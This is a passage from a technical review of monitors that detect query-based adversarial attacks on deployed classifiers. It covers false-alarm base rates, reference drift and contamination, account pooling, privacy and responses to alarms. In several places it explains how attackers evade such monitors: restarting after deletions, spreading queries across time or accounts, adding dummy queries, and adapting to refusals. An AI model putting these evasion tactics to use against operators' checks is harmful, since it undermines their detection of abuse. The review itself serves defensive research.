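Every operator eventually has to delete old queries, and an attacker can then restart. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A monitor that looks strong in a single run can therefore be weak against a patient attacker. None of the three original evaluations included restarts.

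### Making the answers less useful

Ali and colleagues also found that combining the monitors with random resizing and cropping reduced attack success by up to 26.5%. In this method, the operator crops each picture to a random part and enlarges it before classifying it. It is unclear from the abstract whether the 26.5% is in percentage points or a relative reduction.

Randomisation and a history monitor complement each other. Randomisation can give the same picture different answers, so the attacker has to average over many queries to see the effect of a small change. Doubling the random variation in the answers roughly quadruples the number of queries needed for the same precision. The simplest way to average is to repeat a query, which is also the easiest behaviour for a history monitor to detect. But random cropping can remove the part of a picture that matters, so the classifier makes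 more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Changing the scores the operator returns is less reliable. Fu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found that attackers who adjust their tactics could bypass even the best existing defence of this type that an operator can add without access to the classifier's weights. They propose a replacement designed to withstand such attackers.

An operator can also interfere with each query individually, without keeping any history. *Counter-Samples* uses the operator's full knowledge of the classifier to adjust every input to work against the attacker's goal. Across ten query attacks, this made 74.7% of attempts fail on ImageNet and 67.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 13% and 3.5% for the best earlier defences. A quarter to a third of attempts still succeeded, so the defence would make more sense as an addition to a monitor than as a substitute for one.

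A more robust classifier helps too. When Chen and colleagues put their monitor in front of a network trained on adversarial examples, their best NES variant succeeded only 17% of the time, compared with up to 76% on the ordinary network. The hybrid attack's success rate fell from 14% to 5%. The Boundary Attack still succeeded 95% of the time, but triggered 391 alarms per success instead of 288. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also consider defences that react to queries a necessary addition to robust training, but find in their experiments that attackers who adjust to a fixed defence eventually get past it, so the defence has to keep adjusting as well.

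### Divergence monitors and second classifiers

An attacker who knows which statistics a divergence monitor compares can optimise inputs to match the benign values. Chen and colleagues note that even PRADA's test of the distances between queries fails if the attacker adds dummy queries to make those distances look normal. Leong's second-classifier check should also work less well when the attacker targets both classifiers, because they are less likely to disagree on an input that fools both. There is much less evidence on these two points than for history monitors, and most of it is reasoning about how the detectors work.

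## What changes when the monitor runs on real traffic?

Attack queries are rare on most services, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, 100 of which belong to an attack, and its monitor flags every attack query and 0.1% of the others. It then flags 100 attack queries and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flags are right. In general,

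share of flags that are right = ρd / (ρd + (1 − ρ)α)

where ρ is the attack share (here 0.00001), d is the share of attack queries that the monitor flags, and α is the false-positive rate. For half the flags to be right, α would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Missing some attack queries matters much less. A monitor that caught only half of them but flagged just 0.01% of harmless queries would be right about 5% of the time.

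If a person needs a minute to check each flag, 10,100 flags take 168 hours, or a full working day for 21 people.

### Judging windows or accounts

The same traffic fills about 6,700 windows of 1,500 queries. At the 0.3% false-positive rate that Liu and colleagues measured for MMD, the operator would get about 20 false alarms a day. If all 100 attack queries fell in one window, they would make up 6.7% of it, and the monitor would probably flag that window. About one alarm in 21 would then be right. But each alarm covers 1,500 queries, so reviewers would have to check 31,500 queries instead of 10,100, unless they could tell which ones caused the alarm. If the attacker spread the 100 queries over the day, no window would contain enough of them for the monitor to detect.

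Judging whole accounts instead of single queries doesn't automatically help either. Suppose 100,000 customers send 100 queries each, and one of them is the attacker. A monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless accounts raises about 100 false alarms for one correct one, so again only about 1% of its alarms are correct. There are fewer alarms, but the percentage is no better because one in 100,000 accounts is hostile, the same rate as for queries.

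Monitoring by account lets evidence build up across queries. The operator could wait to flag an account until the monitor has flagged five of its queries. If false flags occurred independently at a rate of 0.1%, an honest account with 100 queries would have about a 7 in 100 million chance of reaching five flags. The whole service would then have roughly one false alarm every five months.

In real traffic, though, false flags cluster by account. If all 10,000 come from 100 security cameras, every camera passes the five-flag limit every day, and the operator is back to 100 false alarms for each correct one. Staff could review those accounts once and exempt them, but an attacker who gained access to an exempt account could then search without triggering an alarm.

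### How ordinary variety raises false alarms

Published false-positive rates usually come from curated image datasets. Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. When Li and colleagues sent it a million ImageNet images without clearing its record of past queries, the rate rose to 0.37%. A longer record gives each new image more past queries to match.

They also downloaded 80,000 Flickr photographs for each of 20 keywords. The average false-flag rate was again 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". On stills from YouTube videos of celebrities, the rate was 1.74%, which would mean 174,000 false flags a day on a service that receives 10 million queries a day.

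Li and colleagues removed exact duplicates before these tests. Duplicates made up about 1.3% of the Flickr photographs and 5.7% of the video stills, and Blacklight would have flagged all of them. With duplicates included, the share of images flagged would be about 1.7% and 7.3%. An operator can safely return the earlier answer to an exact duplicate, but has to do so in a separate step before the monitor.

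In the 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues also tried Blacklight on a classifier of film reviews. It flagged three text attacks, on average at their second query, with a false-positive rate of 0.49%. Film reviews differ from one another far more than copies of a newsletter do, so this rate is weak evidence about false positives on email.

Divergence monitors can raise more false alarms when harmless traffic is more varied than the data used to calibrate them. Leong calibrated a KS monitor on harmless prompts from one collection, then tested it on harmless prompts from five kinds of sources, including general chat, code, creative writing and long conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating the threshold on the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

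This was an exploratory test with 3,768 prompts from public collections and a single classifier. It probably understates the problem because Leong left out the creative-writing prompts, 62% of which the classifier wrongly scored as harmful. Live traffic would include such prompts, and their scores would be even further from the reference. Leong also ran CUSUM, which had detected the most diluted attacks in simulation, on mixed traffic. In one run it raised false alarms on nearly every stream, but in another run of nominally the same experiment its false alarm rate rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong could not reconcile the two results and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness.

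Recalibration can also make the monitor miss attacks. Suppose code makes up 20% of the reference and 30% of today's prompts. By the mixture formula, this harmless change can move the KS statistic by up to 0.10, which is also the most that a 10% attack share can move it. A threshold high enough to ignore the change in code prompts will usually miss the attack. The operator could keep a separate reference for each kind of traffic, but each kind would then need either more time to fill its windows or smaller windows with higher thresholds.

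### When to update the reference

A fixed reference goes out of date, but one that is updated with recent traffic can gradually come to include an attack. Suppose a spammer's share of a mail provider's traffic grows from zero by 0.1 percentage points a day, reaching 10% after 100 days. If the provider compares that day's traffic with a clean, fixed reference, it will find a 10-point difference in the spammer's share. If it instead compares each day with the previous 30 days, the difference will stay at about 1.5 points for as long as the growth continues.

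Leong kept the reference fixed during the tests but recommends a rolling one for long deployments, because ordinary traffic drifts. No experiment in the study compares the two under gradual, harmless drift.

Liu and colleagues showed that a monitor can fail badly when its reference contains attack queries. When these made up 5% of the reference, the monitor flagged most clean windows. At 10%, it flagged 93.9% of clean windows and none of the windows with a 10% attack share. It still caught every window made up entirely of attack queries, at every level of contamination. A sudden rise in alarms can therefore be a sign that the reference is at fault.

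They advise starting from trusted data, controlling what enters the reference, and regularly recalibrating the threshold and checking it on recent traffic that wasn't used to set it. Waiting before adding new traffic to the reference should also help against query attacks. Most searches last minutes or days, so a reference containing only traffic more than a week old won't include them while they are running. The delay offers less protection against a campaign that lasts for months.

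Operators of history monitors must choose how long to keep past queries. If Blacklight clears its record every day, an attacker who waits for the reset after each refusal gets barely one useful answer a day. Li and colleagues estimated that HopSkipJump, the fastest of five attacks on CIFAR-10, would then take 1,092 days. The 2023 attack that adjusts its queries in response to refusals did not need to wait. Keeping the record longer would further slow an attacker who waits, but it would require more storage and produce more accidental matches.

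### One account or all of them

Chen and colleagues' monitor needs 51 queries from an account before it can raise an alarm, so it cannot flag an account that sends only 50. A Boundary Attack of 14,720 queries would need about 295 such accounts, so the protection depends on how much an account costs.

Monitoring all accounts together removes this weakness for a monitor like Blacklight, which looks for the closest match, but it creates a new one for a divergence monitor by diluting the attack. If the same 14,720 queries are spread evenly through a day's 10 million, each window of 1,500 contains about two of them, a share far below any that such monitors have detected.

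Pooling also makes some monitors too slow. Li and colleagues stored a million CIFAR-10 images in a single record and measured the delay for new queries. Chen and colleagues' monitor took 12 seconds per query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, compared with 50 milliseconds for the classifier. PRADA would also lose accuracy, because a single query hardly changes the distribution of distances in such a large pool.

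A compromise is to group accounts that seem to belong together, for example because they share a payment card or an internet address. If the operator could link the 295 accounts, the group's windows would contain only attack queries. Liu and colleagues suggest that real deployments use timestamps and account details, but they tested only the text of queries and did not measure how much linking accounts would help. Grouping by address would also put honest people on the same university or office network into one window.

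### Storage, speed and privacy

Blacklight's storage needs are modest. Each fingerprint takes up at most 1.6 kilobytes, so Li and colleagues estimate about 2 gigabytes per million queries. That comes to about 20 gigabytes a day for a service with 10 million daily queries, and about 600 for Facebook's content moderation, which they say processes 300 million images a day.

The time to search the record of past queries stays nearly constant as the record grows, and computing the hashes accounts for 99% of the delay. With a million queries on record, the whole check took 4 to 8 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop CPU and 0.4 milliseconds on a GPU. An ImageNet image took 20 milliseconds on a GPU. At that rate, ten million images a day would keep between two and three GPUs busy if they arrived evenly.

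Storing queries is a privacy problem as well as an expense. The monitor of Chen and colleagues keeps numerical encodings instead of customers' pictures, and Blacklight protects privacy further by keeping hashes, which are hard to turn back into pictures. But an operator who keeps only hashes can't look at the earlier picture that caused an alarm, so reviewers would struggle to tell whether the queries came from a camera or an attacker.

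A shared record can also leak information between customers. If the service refuses a picture that a customer has never sent before, the customer can infer that somebody else recently submitted nearly the same one. For family photographs or medical scans, this leak could be serious. Keeping a separate record for each account would prevent it, but the service would then miss attacks that use several accounts.

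### Responding to an alarm

The best response depends on how often alarms are right, and on how much the attacker can learn from it.

| Response | What the attacker learns | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the query | immediately, that this query was too close to an earlier one | one missing answer |
| Close the account at once | that one of the latest queries caused an alarm | a customer loses the service |
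| Close the account later | less about which query caused the alarm | a customer loses the service, after a delay |
| Return a stored or misleading answer | nothing at first | a customer may get a wrong answer without knowing it |
| Ask a person to review | nothing, while the service keeps answering | staff time, and some loss of privacy |

Li and colleagues chose to refuse queries, because a mistaken refusal does an honest customer little harm and the attacker gains nothing by switching accounts. Refusal works only if the monitor flags nearly all the attack's queries. It also gives the attacker the quickest feedback, which the 2023 attack exploited.

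Closing accounts is a harsh response when only 1% of alarms are right. In the example with 100,000 customers, the operator would close 100 honest accounts a day. If each false alarm hit a different customer, more than a third of the customers would lose their accounts within a year.

Delaying an account's closure hides which query caused the alarm, but gives the attacker more answers. Closing accounts only when their query count reaches a power of two can double the queries an attacker gets from each, so Chen and colleagues also describe a finer schedule, with checkpoints at 50 queries and then at counts 10% apart. The attacker gets at most 10% more queries, and their strongest attack would still need about 88 accounts, down from 97. But each closure could reveal up to 6.7 bits about their encoder. That limit is higher than their estimate for immediate closure, so it doesn't guarantee any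 improvement in secrecy.

Li and colleagues decided against giving attackers misleading answers because computing them takes extra work and the operator has to keep track of what it has told each attacker.

Human review is too slow to stop a search that can finish within minutes. Reviewers are more useful for deciding whether to close an account after the service has automatically refused its suspicious queries. Wrongly refusing a query does less harm than wrongly closing an account, so only the refusals are automatic.

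### Evidence from services in operation

Blacklight's false positives, Leong's mixed traffic and Liu and colleagues' windows all come from public data that researchers arranged to resemble traffic. A limited literature search found no operator's figures for how often a query monitor's alarms are correct on a live service. The search did not cover AI providers' own statements about monitoring accounts or batches of queries, so such figures may exist.

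Operators have reason to publish little about their monitors, since the details help people avoid them. Very few published works examine realistic systems either, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023), which notes that researchers usually attack a model by itself, while a real attacker has to get past the larger system around it.

There is slightly more evidence about what attackers do. Apruzzese and colleagues, whose study of a phishing detector found attackers cropping and blurring images, titled their paper "Real attackers don't compute gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a single real attacker who computed gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) reports the same for attacks on network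 intrusion detectors, which outsiders normally can't query. It also describes the view of Apruzzese's group that the most practical attacks on these detectors are simple blind changes that need no answers from the classifier. A query monitor would have no search to detect in such attacks.

An attacker can search without computing gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker might make random changes to a file and keep the best result. This is still a query attack if the attacker uses the deployed classifier to learn which result is best. Real attackers also don't need their changes to be invisible, so their successive queries may differ more from one another than those in laboratory attacks. Monitors that look for near-copies may therefore do worse against them.

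*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world cases, taken mainly from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. In some cases, academics had attacked a production system or a simulation of one without malice, and it was unclear who would want to carry out such an attack for real. In others, the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. A catalogue like this can show that an attack is possible, but not how common attacks are, because it leaves out the attacks that nobody noticed and the ordinary traffic around them. The attack share in the arithmetic at the start of this section is therefore an assumption. If the true share were ten times higher, about 9% of the flags would be right instead of 1%.
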